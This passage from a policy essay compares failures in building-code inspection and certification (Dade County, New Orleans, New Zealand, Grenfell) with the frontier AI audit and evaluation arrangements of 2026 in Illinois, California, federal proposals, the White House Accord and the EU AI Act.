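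| Field inspection | 23 | Number and experience of inspectors, detail of inspections, final checks |

ISO converts the total into a grade from 1, the best, to 10. Insurers can offer lower premiums for wind or earthquake cover in places with good grades. ISO's suggested discounts are largest for grades 1 to 3, smaller for 4 to 7 and smaller again for 8 and 9, with none for grade 10. An insurer generally applies the grade only to buildings constructed after the department earned it, because better inspection of new construction doesn't improve older buildings. Homeowners therefore have a small financial reason to want a competent department.

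The grades mostly measure whether a department has the means to do good work. ISO can count inspectors and read their checklists, but it doesn't reopen walls to look for what they missed. A department can also get a low grade because its code is old, even if its inspectors are excellent, or because it has hardly any inspectors to enforce a new code.

Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, used the grades to study inspection and wind losses in Florida, where every community has the same statewide code. They found that the code itself had the largest effect, and that losses were lower still, by a smaller amount, in communities that administered and enforced it well. This is better evidence on inspection than officials' reports, because insurance claims measure actual damage. It isn't conclusive, because towns that can afford a good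 building department may also have better builders and wealthier owners who maintain their roofs.

The study compared better and worse departments, and none of its communities had a strict code with nobody checking, so the small extra effect doesn't show that Florida could do without inspectors. The 72% reduction is the effect of an enforced code. California's rules on clearing vegetation give some indication of what happens without enforcement. They applied to old and new houses, but Baylis and Boomhower note that officials enforced them mainly at the time of construction and made little effort with existing homes.

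### Who wrote the rules that worked

The case for adopting a strict code is strongest where a hazard is common and the existing rules are weak. The case for adopting every new edition everywhere is much weaker. Spending on inspectors probably reduces losses too, but no study here gives a reliable estimate of how much an additional inspector reduces them.

The studies also provide little evidence about who should write the rules. California's legislature and state agencies wrote its wildfire requirements. Florida based its 2001 code on a private model code from Southern Building Code Congress International and added its own wind provisions. Both states reduced their losses, so public and private authors can each produce a good rule. But the states faced different hazards, and the economists compared houses built with and without a rule, not rules by different authors.

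FEMA's engineers used to examine damaged buildings and propose improvements to the ICC's codes. NPR reported that in 2025 the agency took its name off proposals it had already submitted on wind, earthquakes and floods. Losing a participant with that experience seems likely to make the codes worse, but no one has measured how much difference FEMA's proposals made, so the effect is hard to judge.

A fair test of whether it matters who writes a code would compare similar buildings, with similar hazards and inspectors, under rules written by different bodies. It would also need good loss records, which frontier AI lacks. The ICC's energy code may come closest, because government officials voted on the 2021 edition and appointed committees decided the 2024 one, but the ICC's Board changed the 2024 edition on appeal, and states amend both. Economists would also have to detect the effect of a voting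 rule on household energy bills, when they have struggled to agree on the effect of the code itself.

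## What inquiries into building failures found

Insurance claims can show that losses were higher where a building department was weak, but not how its inspectors worked. To learn that, investigators can question the inspectors, read their records and examine the wreckage. They have done this after failures in Florida, New Orleans, New Zealand and London, where different bodies wrote the rules and different people checked the work.

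### Hurricane Andrew, 1992

Hurricane Andrew struck southern Dade County, Florida, on 24 August 1992. It destroyed 28,066 homes, damaged another 107,380 and left 180,000 people homeless, according to *Emergency Decisionmaking During the State of Florida's Response to Hurricane Andrew* (Maher, 1993). Many people considered the county's building code among the best in the country. Local industry groups had helped to draft the code, which the county adopted in 1957, according to Miami-Dade County's *History of the South Florida Building Code*. County commissioners could amend it, a Board of Rules and Appeals interpreted it, and county inspectors checked construction work.

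Many officials at first blamed the wind, which they put at 160 miles per hour, more than the code required houses to withstand. But that September, the Los Angeles Times' *Shoddy Housing Poses New Woes for Floridians* reported that scientists from the Wind Engineering Research Council estimated that winds near the ground had peaked at 110 to 125 miles per hour. If the scientists were right, houses that met the code should have survived.

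The pattern of damage also suggested that the buildings were at fault. Maher summarises a Miami Herald investigation, which found that many of the worst-hit neighbourhoods were far from the strongest winds. Houses built since 1980 were 68% more likely to be uninhabitable than older ones. Economists later found the opposite in places that had tightened their codes. Engineers working for an insurer inspected 121 houses where sustained winds had stayed below 120 miles per hour, and 70% had damage traceable to code violations.

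The county's inspectors had little time to find those violations. Getter (1992), in *Do Builders' Bucks Buy Political Power?*, reported for the Miami Herald that the number of inspections each was supposed to make rose from 22 a day in 1985 to 29 in 1990. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than 17 minutes for each, including the drive. A retired inspector recalled spending half an hour to an hour on an inspection in the 1960s and 1970s. Investigators who followed one inspector found that he spent 64 minutes on 38 inspections, about 100 seconds each, and approved 30 of them. Another inspector said he once received a route sheet with 110 stops.

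Some inspectors told Getter that they could do many inspections a day properly if the houses were close together, and the chief inspector suspected errors in the county's data. But the county's head of code compliance thought nobody should do more than 20 a day, and JLC's *Twenty Years Later, Florida Looks Back at Hurricane Andrew* (2012) puts a realistic number at 12 to 15.

The county had plenty of warning. In 1976 a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can investigate local government, concluded that Dade had given in to the building industry instead of requiring proper inspections. In 1990 inspectors told another grand jury that many of their inspections had been inadequate or falsified, and blamed the daily workload. Investigators for that jury caught inspectors sleeping in a car and watching women bowl during working hours. Permit fees paid for enforcement, and a former commissioner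 said the county repeatedly raised the fees but did not keep up with the need for inspections.

The code itself had become weaker, so better inspectors would not have fixed everything. The grand jury that reported in December 1992 criticised the Board of Rules and Appeals for recommending approval of particle board, stapled roofing, lighter roof felt and windows without storm shutters. It linked about 85% of the property destruction to failures of roofs and roofing materials. It also found that the board had conflicts of interest, kept "pathetic" records and gave the construction industry too much influence.

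County commissioners appointed the board. By Getter's count, the building industry supplied about 27% of the money that major commission candidates raised between 1980 and 1990. Builders' groups said their donations got them a hearing but didn't buy votes. An engineer who had served on the board said trade unions regarded him as their appointee and told him how to vote on controversial matters. He didn't always vote as they told him to, and he lost his seat.

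Builders also had influence at the state level. Florida passed a law in the mid-1980s requiring coastal buildings to withstand 140-mile-per-hour winds, then lowered the requirement to 110 after a campaign led by builders, according to the Los Angeles Times. The ICC's rule that only officials cast the final vote on the model code would not have prevented any of this, because the industry could still seek changes from the people who adopted and interpreted the code.

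Inspectors also left some judgements to private engineers. Builders submitted letters in which an engineer certified that a product, such as a factory-made roof truss, met the code. Inspectors rarely challenged the letters, and one former inspector said he had no idea how good they were. Trusses failed repeatedly in the storm.

One house gives a rough idea of what a careful second inspection could do. In 1976 an inspection supervisor found violations that another inspector had missed in a dentist's half-built house. After the county stopped the job and an engineer judged the house unsafe in hurricane winds, the owner hired a new contractor, and the house later survived Hurricane Andrew.

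According to the Miami Herald's *In the wake of past catastrophes, Hurricane Andrew and ValuJet lessons have endured*, Dade replaced its oversight board and strengthened its code within seven months of Hurricane Andrew, on the advice of a new committee that included engineers, architects and a meteorologist. A March 1993 ordinance also required the county to have a specialist to examine structural plans. From 1994, new homes in South Florida needed storm shutters or impact-resistant windows, according to the Miami Herald's *Hurricane Andrew's legacy* (2022). Enforcement may have taken longer to fix, since the Miami-Dade State Attorney's Office's *Grand Jury Reports* lists two more inquiries in 1997 into the department that regulated building.

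The state took longer to change its rules. Since 1974, Florida had let each local government choose one of four codes, then amend and enforce it as it saw fit, according to FEMA's *The Role of Florida's Building Codes in 2018 Hurricane Michael*. The statewide code replaced Dade's code in 2002. Builders argued for looser rules because of the cost, but Dade and neighbouring Broward County kept stricter requirements than the rest of the state.

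### The Hard Rock Hotel, 2019

Inspectors in Dade admitted that they were rushing, whereas official records in New Orleans listed inspections that had never taken place.

Part of the Hard Rock Hotel, an 18-storey building under construction, collapsed in October 2019, killing three workers and injuring 18 other people. City policy required inspectors to visit in person, and the city's files contained passing reports for the concrete pours. Simmerman and Hammer (2020) compared those reports with the city's tracking data for its inspectors' cars and found that no inspector had driven within two blocks of the hotel on 1 October, the day an inspector approved a pour near the top of the building.

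WWL-TV and the local newspaper identified at least six such reports by the same inspector in 2019. Tracking data alone could mislead, because an inspector might park elsewhere and walk to the site. But the construction superintendent's daily logs also indicated that she hadn't been there, according to WBRZ's *Former New Orleans building inspector under fire for alleged role in Hard Rock Hotel collapse*.

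The city's inspector general, an independent watchdog, investigated three inspectors who had worked on the hotel and concluded that they had missed inspections of the pours on each floor but issued passing reports anyway. The office then audited inspections across the city between April 2019 and March 2020. Inspectors had not gone to the site for 20% of the inspections reviewed and had spent ten minutes or less on 40%, according to the findings reprinted in SAFTENG's *City of New Orleans Office of Inspector General (OIG) conducted a performance audit*. Reporters had already found the same 20% figure, according to the New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's report shows building safety inspections lacking prior to Hard Rock collapse* (2022).

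If inspectors skipped visits at random, a building that needed five inspections would have had about a 67% chance of missing at least one. The owner would have had five passing reports whether or not every visit took place. The grades that insurers use for building departments could easily fail to reflect skipped visits too.

The missing inspections may not have caused the collapse. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited 12 companies. It found that the project's engineering firm had failed to adequately design, review or approve steel bolt connections that affected the building's structure, according to Insurance Journal's *12 Companies Cited by OSHA in New Orleans Hard Rock Hotel Collapse* (2020). Someone reviewing the drawings would have had a better chance of noticing a badly designed connection than an inspector watching a concrete pour. But OSHA regulates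 employers, so its citations could not settle how much blame the city deserved.

The city suspended two inspectors. Four months earlier, a third had pleaded guilty to taking $65,000 in bribes, according to WorkCompCentral's *City Inspectors Suspended for Allegedly False Reports on Doomed Hard Rock Hotel*. The inspector general recommended felony charges against one of the hotel's inspectors. The auditors recommended that the department check every quarter that the trackers worked, have inspectors complete a detailed checklist for each visit, and have supervisors review the files. The trackers are probably the most useful of these measures because they create a record that the inspector doesn't write, while an inspector can falsify a checklist just like a passing report.

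### New Zealand's leaking houses

Dade's code contained many prescriptive rules, and builders had begun using products that its writers had not imagined in 1957. *Hurricane Andrew* (2015), a forensic engineering paper, argues that prescriptive codes in general have this weakness, because they draw on past experience that is already out of date and fail when designs change. New Zealand had tried to avoid this problem.

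New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 and the code that followed relied on performance requirements. For example, outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but builders could choose how. They could follow an officially accepted method or persuade the approver that another would work. The approver could be the local council or a private certifier, a company that competed with the council for the job.

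During the 1990s, many builders fixed smooth, plaster-like cladding directly to the timber frames of houses, which often had small eaves or none. Water got in around windows and joints and had no gap to drain through. Some of the frames were untreated timber, which rotted. An inspector can quickly measure an escape window but may see nothing wrong at the final inspection with a wall that will leak in five years. The approver therefore needed good evidence that the new cladding would last, but often had little.

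In February 2002, the Building Industry Authority, the national body that oversaw the system, appointed a three-person group to investigate. On 31 August the group delivered its main findings and 20 sets of recommendations in Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*. The investigators criticised the authority that had appointed them. Laxon, in the New Zealand Herald, quotes the group's conclusion that the authority had too little power and "needs teeth and needs to show them occasionally".

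The final section of Hunn and colleagues' report called the Building Act fundamentally sound but in need of revision, according to Scoop's *Final Section of the "Hunn Report" released*. They did not reject performance requirements, but they described the Act's administration as light-handed and asked whether a more rigorous approach under the same law would have caught the problem earlier. The authority told the responsible minister about the leaks only on 30 April 2002, ten weeks after appointing the investigators, and its chairman later apologised, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

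Peter May, who had helped survey American building departments, argued in a 2003 article on the crisis that performance requirements need stronger accountability than New Zealand had provided. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming private certifiers alone, because councils also approved inadequate drawings and issued final certificates without completing their inspections. No suitable advanced training was available to council inspectors or private certifiers, and the government had dropped its apprenticeship scheme for builders.

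Private certifiers made it harder to settle who should pay for repairs. In the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Putman v Jenmark Homes* (2004), a couple brought a claim against their builder, a certifying company and three others. Councils and their ratepayers ended up paying for many repairs because a certifying company can close or run out of money more easily than a council can.

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the problem affected about 42,000 homes in New Zealand, a country of about four million people, and would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 a home. The number of homes was very uncertain, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, because owners often don't know a wall is rotting until someone opens it.

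Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004. A government department took over from the authority, the bodies that approve building work had to be accredited, and builders later needed licences for important work on houses. Private certifiers largely disappeared after insurers stopped covering them for leaks.

### Grenfell Tower, 2017

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of public housing in London. During a refurbishment, contractors covered it with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core, which burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire reached the panels and spread up and around the building, killing 72 people.

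The government had written both the law and the official guidance on following it. The law set a performance requirement that outside walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", but in practice designers relied on the guidance, known as Approved Document B. It allowed outer surfaces rated Class 0, a rating based on small tests of how a surface behaved in a fire. A panel could get this rating even if its core was highly combustible. The guidance had a stricter rule for insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings, but readers disagreed about whether a panel's core counted as filler.

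In a large-scale test in 2001, panels with the same kind of core as those later used on Grenfell Tower burned violently. The Grenfell inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised the government for keeping the result confidential and failing to tighten the guidance.

The Building Research Establishment, which carried out that test, had been a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. It then earned fees from manufacturers for testing their products while advising the government on fire safety. The inquiry found unprofessional conduct and a lack of scientific rigour in much of its work on outside walls, which left it open to manipulation by manufacturers.

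Some manufacturers took advantage of this. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards in the test wall, then did not mention the boards in its marketing. Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, relied for years on a single test from 2005, even after changing the product. Arconic, which made the panels, knew that they performed much worse when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell than when fixed flat, and the inquiry found that it had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic denies misleading anyone. Housing Today's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* lists both the manufacturers' dishonesty and decades of government failure among the causes of the deaths.

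The last check was building control, the English term for plan review and inspection. Developers could choose between the council's inspectors and a private firm, so both had a reason to keep clients happy. Grenfell's inspector worked for the council. According to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, people on the project saw the inspector mainly as a source of help rather than an impartial check. Public inspectors still have a conflict of interest if their department has to compete for fees.

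Judith Hackitt, a former chair of Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the government's review of building rules after the Grenfell Tower fire. In a lecture on 23 September 2026, she said she had found "a highly prescriptive set of rules, but with little or no enforcement", according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes*. The guidance was legally optional, but people often treated it as a set of rules to satisfy. She was most shocked by how many of these people had known before the fire that the system was broken and that others were cutting corners.

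Hackitt also said that AI developers had failed to consider the risks alongside the technology, and that "we cannot just let it run rampant". This is a general warning, and her evidence about buildings is stronger because she investigated them.

Judith Hackitt's review led to the Building Safety Regulator, which now handles building control for high-rise housing in England. Developers of those buildings can no longer choose who checks them, but developers of most other buildings still can. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry went further, recommending a single construction regulator reporting to one minister and an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control at all. The Building Control Independent Panel has since reported that the system suffers from conflicts of interest, fragmentation, uneven capacity and inconsistent oversight.

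According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, by September 2026 reforms to product rules had given manufacturers and construction firms new duties to ensure that products are safe, with possible prison sentences for those who fail. The government has also set out requirements for safety assessments and clear labels, along with new public testing capacity, which would restore some of what the state gave up in 1997.

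### The case for private certifiers

Even after New Zealand and Grenfell, American states are giving private certifiers more work, mostly for speed. Construction comes in booms, and a city can't hire and train inspectors as fast as builders can start houses. Dade responded by giving each inspector more houses. It also struggled to recruit, because the job required construction experience and younger people could earn more elsewhere. One inspector left after three months for a better job, and another had joined at 65. A private firm can raise pay or bring in staff from another city much more easily.

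A public monopoly can also cause delays. After England's new regulator took over approvals for high-rise housing, many applications took far longer than its 12-week target for new buildings, and such delays hurt people who need homes.

Florida has let owners hire private firms for plan review and inspection since 2002. The local building official still issues the permit and can audit the firm's work. A 2023 Texas law lets applicants use an outside reviewer or inspector if the local authority is more than 15 days late. A 2025 California law lets applicants for smaller residential buildings hire a private plan checker when the local department is too slow. The Texas and California laws give cities a reason to keep up, and owners who are content with the public service don't have to pay for another.

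These laws make more certifiers available, but they generally let the person who wants the approval choose the certifier. Florida and Texas bar people from checking their own work, but a certifier who fails too many houses can still lose customers to a more lenient one. The same might happen to AI evaluators if developers choose and pay their own. If the city assigned certifiers from a list, that would largely remove the pressure to be lenient while keeping the extra staff.

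Auditing is the other safeguard, and it need not be expensive. If an inspector skips 20% of visits, the rate in New Orleans, and an auditor checks ten of that inspector's reports at random against tracking data, the auditor has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false report. Catching poor judgement is harder because someone has to reinspect the work, ideally before the builder covers it.

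### Buildings that held

Inquiries start with a failure and work backwards, so they can make every weakness they find look like a cause. New Orleans inspectors skipped about a fifth of their visits, yet most of the buildings they were supposed to check are still standing. Builders usually have their own reasons to avoid a collapse, and many designs have enough spare strength to survive a mistake. The squat concrete houses built in Dade County before 1957 survived Hurricane Andrew partly because their design tolerated poor workmanship, according to the Los Angeles Times.

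Surveys after later storms give some idea of what worked. FEMA (2020) reports that its teams saw structural systems designed and built after Andrew perform successfully in the 2004 hurricanes. IBHS's *Observations Of Building Performance in Southwest Florida During Hurricane Ian (2022)*, from an insurer-funded research institute, examined images of 3,646 single-family homes and found that those built under the modern Florida code performed exceptionally well structurally. Aerial and street-level images can't show water damage inside, and the structural findings leave out areas where storm surge did the damage. Florida changed its code, products and enforcement after Andrew, so the surveys can't be used to measure how much each contributed.

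No grand jury investigated rushed inspectors in counties that Hurricane Andrew missed. To learn how often overworked inspectors lead to disaster, researchers would need to examine departments like Dade's in places that no hurricane had hit.

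## Laws and commitments on frontier AI evaluation in late 2026

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check each company mainly against a document the company wrote, whereas Dade County's inspectors, though badly rushed, had a building code to check houses against. No other American government requires as much of developers as Illinois. Other states and the White House have mostly asked them to disclose what they do or to volunteer for testing. The European Union has stronger powers, but it also lets developers choose many of the tests.

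### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) into law on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law on frontier AI, after California's and New York's, and the first to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a safety framework and an audit start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

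The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines the framework as the developer's own written procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks "compliance" with the law's section on frameworks, then writes a report on whether the developer complied, with recommendations.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that every new model will take a hacking test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test with the full budget. An auditor who thinks the budget was far too small can presumably recommend a larger one, but the developer still seems to have complied with the framework.

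This could reward vague promises. A developer that promises twelve runs of a hard test and completes eleven has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is hard to fault. Publicity may help a little, because the law also has rules on publishing audit results, and customers could notice if one company promises much less than another. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. People harmed by a model can't sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

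Letting each company write its own rules probably spares Illinois the legal objection that defeated Pennsylvania's accessibility rules, because a framework binds only the company that wrote it. It also lets a developer replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a shift away from relying on developer-written documents and self-reported compliance. This is true of compliance, but the developer still writes the framework, which is the most important document.

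### California and Virginia prepare for auditors

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Advocates also wanted the California and New York laws to require audits, according to MultiState, but neither does.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies power to verify their claims. Legislatures may get stuck with bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later.

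This is a reasonable start, but it depends on the state's ability to tell a good safety test from a poor one. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A state office that receives a developer's report on a hacking test may have no independent result to compare it with.

In 2026 California passed two laws on third-party AI auditors and verifiers. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these measures. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

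Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license these organisations and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois requires an audit but doesn't specify in any detail what a good one involves. California is working out what a good auditor does, and although it doesn't require developers to hire one, its work could help guide the Illinois audits. Several of the largest developers are in San Francisco, so an auditor working there would presumably have to register in California even for an audit that Illinois requires, and might follow the standards California's working groups produce. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise. But no law requires California to finish the standards by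 then or Illinois to accept them.

### Federal testing by consent

CAISI, the federal testing centre, works with developers that agree to take part. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (therustproof, 2026), an anonymous blog post published in May, reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, focused on hacking and biological weapons. The post called CAISI a "federal gatekeeper", which greatly overstates its power, because CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found but cannot block the model's release.

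President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval for AI products. If government testers found something alarming, they could warn the developer and try to persuade it to wait, but the order gives them no way to stop it from releasing the model.

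The new order was still a change of direction for Trump. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which placed reporting duties on developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the new order "a full circle, completed in 17 months", although the review is now voluntary.

The order applies to "covered frontier models". Agencies including NIST had 60 days to set up a classified testing process for deciding which models qualify, and the National Security Agency (NSA) formally decides. The government therefore writes the test, which is unusual among American arrangements for frontier AI, but the public can't read it and developers can decline to take part.

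On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security, but they wanted to know the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and how it operates. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

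Kansas judges made a similar complaint about the electrical code in 1919. There is a better reason to keep AI test questions secret, because published questions could end up in a model's training data, and questions about biological weapons might help someone build one. But those risks are a poor reason to hide who runs the tests, how long they get, or what happens after a bad result.

There is also a risk of favouritism. The blogger Goryachev reports that the government finalised the framework by early August with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that the companies helped set the threshold for covered models. If he is right, four developers helped decide which models the government would ask to see, under terms their smaller competitors couldn't read.

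### A draft law that would license auditors

The most detailed American plan is a discussion draft dated 2 June, the same day as the executive order. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), written by a Republican from California and a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposes a federal system of licensed auditors. The system would cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

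The system would work as follows:

1. Each large developer writes and publishes a framework, including its own risk thresholds, within a year of the law's passage.
2. An organisation that wants to audit developers applies to CAISI for a licence. It proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date.
3. CAISI grants the licence if it finds the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.
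4. The developer hires a licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and also whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.
5. The auditor reports to CAISI. The developer has 30 days to respond, and must include the auditor's signed opinion on whether its planned fixes are adequate.

The second half of step 4 is the main improvement on Illinois, because a developer with a vague framework could pass a compliance check and still get a bad report. The draft also deals with outdated tests better than most building laws deal with outdated codes, because CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete.

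But the auditors would need to know how much mitigation is enough. The draft calls for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 6%, an expected loss of $60 billion. Two competent auditors could easily disagree by that much, and no current test could show which was right. They would also have to estimate the benefits, which takes very different skills from testing a model for hacking.

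Congress would set the principle, but private auditors and CAISI would make most of the judgements about acceptable risk. The draft itself defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that certain uses or behaviour of a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's framework, so the federal law could require the company to manage many risks that it doesn't count as severe.

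The developer would still choose its auditor, so auditors would face the same pressure to be lenient as Florida's private certifiers. CAISI could, however, make rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and discipline auditors who gave in to that pressure. The draft would also protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would probably attract more auditors, because insurers would be reluctant to cover a billion-dollar AI disaster, and New Zealand's private certifiers didn't last long without insurance. But a merely careless auditor would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

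Enforcement would stay with public officials. Federal and state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, for example if a developer refused to hire an auditor or give it access. The audit section doesn't directly penalize a developer for a bad report, although CAISI could write rules on when a developer must correct a problem. Leaving penalties to public officials should help the scheme survive the kind of constitutional challenge the horseracing authority has faced.

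The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate deployment and use. This might override much of Illinois's audit requirement. The ban, the federal audits and the framework requirement would all expire three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed them. Audits would start after a year, so each developer would go through only about four rounds before they expired. The three-year limit makes sense for an experiment, but it gives organisations less reason to invest in becoming auditors.

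None of this is close to becoming law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal AI safety legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

### The White House Accord

Trump turned instead to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the Accord isn't limited to systems that outperform people at everything.

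It calls for four layers of checks on frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- **Controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. This includes hacking, biological and chemical risks, and preventing models from breaking into systems themselves.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
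- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The design is sensible because someone who finds a problem can report it to directors who don't run the project, rather than only to a manager with a launch date to meet. But the companies promised to set up the checks, not to pass them, and the White House announced no way to enforce that promise. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

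The Accord also doesn't say who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), the head of an auditing firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* that it sets no qualifications, doesn't define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the most serious risks, and still say it had kept its promise. Desai's firm sells this kind of work and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap. Trump unintentionally supported her argument when he told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models because, if he is right, it matters a great deal which outsiders a company picks.

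On 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed deadlines with a White House task force. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

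The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to use, and those standards will be internal. An auditor that helps draft them will partly be judging its own work; otherwise, the company will have chosen both the auditor and the standards. The companies and the task force have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to a Chinese account of the meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

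The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, and they acknowledged in the Accord that these might one day become law. For now, the companies that would have to follow the standards are the only ones with an agreed role in writing them. Home builders never had that much control over the ICC's codes, even with their reserved committee seats.

### The European Union

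The EU comes closest to assigning all three jobs. Its AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American draft's threshold.

The EU AI Act gives little detail on how to run an evaluation. Independent experts consulted developers, academics and campaign groups, and filled in some of the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they are complying with the Act, while those that don't must show this another way. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

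Under the safety chapter, the developer writes its own framework, sets its own risk levels and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it could also let a developer avoid outside evaluation by not searching very hard.

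The code is meant to be temporary. The EU normally asks its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for its product laws. Both are private associations of national standards organisations. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the law's requirements. This is much like a state adopting a particular edition of a model code, except that companies can usually choose another way to comply.

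CEN and CENELEC have been working on AI standards since before the Act passed, but the Commission's main request concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than tests of frontier models. That work was originally due in April 2025, but the first draft didn't reach public consultation until that October. Developers of frontier models have had to rely on the code instead.

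The AI Office has more power than any American body that tests AI. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, but the office still has to show that an evaluation was inadequate, which is harder without an agreed standard for evaluations.

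### Audits with no standard to audit against

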